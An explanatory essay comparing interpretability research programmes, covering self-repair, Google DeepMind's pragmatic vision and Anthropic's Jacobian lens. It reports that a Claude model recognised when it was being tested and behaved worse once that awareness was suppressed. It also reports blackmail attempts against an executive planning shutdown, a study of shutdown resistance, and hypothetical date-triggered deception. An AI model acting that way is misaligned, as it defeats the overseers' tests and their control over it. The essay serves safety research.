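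Suppose that head A adds 3 to the score for "Mary", a backup head adds nothing, and a negative head subtracts half of the total, leaving a score of 1.5. When a researcher ablates head A, the backup head adds 2 and the negative head subtracts 1, leaving a score of 1. Head A seems to account for only a third of the original score, although it had supplied all the support for "Mary". Ablating only the backup head changes nothing, so that head seems irrelevant. Ablating both heads reduces the score to zero.

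An approximate argument usually leaves out parts that seem to have little effect, and the backup head would be one of them. Testing parts in combination would reveal its role, but there are too many combinations to try. A set of 1,000 omitted parts contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

### Replies to the objection

The objection to the first version applies to a person working alone, not to someone who can question an AI system that has read the explanation. Some people would not call that human understanding, but whether the system's answers are right matters more for a safety decision.

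Every method has difficulty ruling out hidden structure. A developer who only tests a model's behaviour can't rule out a mechanism that the tests never trigger, and neither can a researcher who uses simple interpretability tools. Certainty is therefore out of reach, but ambitious interpretability may still miss less than the alternatives.

Self-repair is mainly a problem for researchers who ablate parts one at a time. A full explanation of the weights would cover the backup head and when it becomes active. Causal scrubbing also avoids some of the problem, because if the explanation is right, the swaps cause no damage for the model to repair. Researchers can also ablate many randomly chosen parts at once, which samples the combinations without trying them all. But these methods work best for checking an explanation that is already nearly complete, and self-repair makes it harder to produce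 one.

Another commenter on Gao's post argues that there is a limit to what less ambitious methods can achieve. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a warning signal, it may learn to hide whatever the signal detects. Understanding the cause would give developers a chance to correct it directly. This commenter thinks people should judge ambitious research by where it could lead after ten years and a lot of AI labour, even if current results look very limited.

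The objection is convincing against perfect understanding but less so against approximate understanding, because nobody has measured how much more reliable approximate understanding would be than the alternatives. The original critic likes most of the research Gao wants to pursue and thinks much of it is more likely than other work to apply to very different AI systems.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

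*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives three main reasons why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Newer models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques also work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on agents that use tools.

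The team lists several obstacles to full understanding, including superposition and self-repair. It sees no sign that sparse autoencoders will stop making substantial errors, or that models trained to be interpretable will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was part of the evidence. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced activations. It now thinks this measure revealed little about whether they were useful. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

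The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well in every one of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but partly because it could tell they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts to get a direction *v* for this awareness, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

*h* → *h* − *αv*

where *h* is an activation and *α* sets the strength. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

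This was useful because it revealed bad behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. But it couldn't show that 8% was the full amount, since subtracting the direction removed only some of the model's awareness of being tested. Changing a model's activations can also have side effects, and Google DeepMind says it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness.

Wiblin (2025), who interviewed Nanda that July, describes a similarly modest goal of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and relying on other safety methods for the rest. That could be enough if the misses were random, but it would be much less reassuring if the method always missed the same concepts.

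The two programmes disagree most about how to measure progress. Gao wants explanations to pass stricter tests of faithfulness, while Google DeepMind would judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. One reply to Google DeepMind's pragmatic proposal argues that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to plan this way, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that looking inside a model adds overhead, yet methods that do so must compete with methods that don't, so researchers will keep whatever performs best on the task, even if it doesn't improve their understanding.

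The team answers that a task can itself test understanding. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find it. This removes some of the disagreement, but people can succeed at such a task by finding one mechanism, without accounting for the whole model. The team also says that it can't rule out that the ambitious programme will succeed, and that its advice is about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

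The pragmatic approach has produced investigations of particular behaviours, including Google DeepMind's study of why some models resist being shut down. In 2026, Nanda and two researchers he mentors, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested a new method from Anthropic for reading concepts from a model's activations. (They did this through MATS, a research training programme, so it is not direct evidence of what his team at Google DeepMind has achieved.)

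### Explaining a model on a narrow set of inputs

As a compromise, Gao suggests explaining an existing model in fine detail but only on a small set of important inputs. Researchers could train a sparse model to match the existing one on those inputs, with bridges between the two models. Or they could make only part of a network sparse and confine a behaviour to that part using gradient routing, a training method that controls which weights particular data can change.

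Explaining a single behaviour is appealing because far fewer parts of the model might matter. If a behaviour depended on one weight in a million, a model with a trillion weights would have a million to explain. At fifty weights a page, the explanation would fill 20,000 pages, which is long, but a team or an AI system could work through it. A nearly complete explanation could even support a limited claim of absence, such as that nothing else in the model affects whether it refuses a given set of requests.

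Refusal is a good candidate because people can see when it happens and collect examples. Google DeepMind mentions the claim that a single direction in activation space controls refusal. If the claim is true, removing that direction should make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A successful test would support a narrow explanation of how the model turns a judgement that a request is harmful into a refusal, but would not explain how the model makes that judgement.

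Examples of deception are harder to collect, because researchers must first recognise it. They could use cases where the model was caught, or train a model to deceive, but this would leave out the most worrying examples, which nobody has noticed. If a model deceives people only when a document mentions a certain date, and none of the examples includes such a document, even a perfect explanation of the model's behaviour on those examples will miss the mechanism behind the deception.

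A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asks whether many explanations of this kind could together cover all the relevant inputs. This may be possible, but it could take an enormous number of explanations. The sparse Python models, for example, use different circuits for different templates of the same task. Somebody would also have to check that the explanations agree on the inputs they share, and that no important input is left out.

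### Reading concepts without tracing circuits

The other compromise is to cover all kinds of input but read only a rough summary of the model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

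*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

where *h*_ℓ,*t* is the activation at token *t* and *h*_final,*t*′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. They average it over 1,000 prompts to separate what the model is generally ready to say from what it happens to say in one context. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ and convert the result into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary.

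In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers, although none of these words was in the sentence. The lens vectors also affect what the model does. In a case where it had thought of soccer, researchers swapped the "soccer" vector for the "rugby" one, and the model said it had thought of rugby.

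Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 of these vectors are active at a time and account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Suppressing this small share hardly affected the model's ability to classify sentiment or find answers in a passage, but strong suppression brought its accuracy on questions with several reasoning steps close to zero.

The lens also gave useful results in safety tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and ignored them in its reply. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did so in none of 180 runs, but attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fictional" and "simulation".

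Nanda reviewed the paper for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He finds the blackmail readings fairly persuasive but is more cautious about the effect of removing the vectors. Removing them might only stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, and that omission could affect what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

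One of the method's main advantages is that it takes little computation. Nanda's group built a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight chips, though they did little checking. Training a transcoder takes far more computation, even for a much smaller model.

But the lens doesn't explain how the model computes anything. Nanda's review distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the lens in the first group. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are related. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, so he would use it to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test.

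When his group tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, the tests on several languages and on spelling mistakes worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because the model was weaker. On questions that required two facts, changing the final answer directly worked better than changing the intermediate fact, so the test gave little evidence that the model used that fact.

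The lens can also show only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's group found that these appeared when the model read an ambiguous sentence. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same idea, but the standard lens has no token to show it. Other methods avoid this limit by describing activations in full sentences, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that these descriptions take more resources to produce and may include things that are not in the activations.

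A lens reading with no suspicious words is weak evidence that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can carry out well-practised tasks without using the representations the lens detects, and they warn that misbehaviour might become just as automatic if training reinforced it enough. They recommend using the lens alongside other auditing methods and don't claim that monitoring it would be enough.
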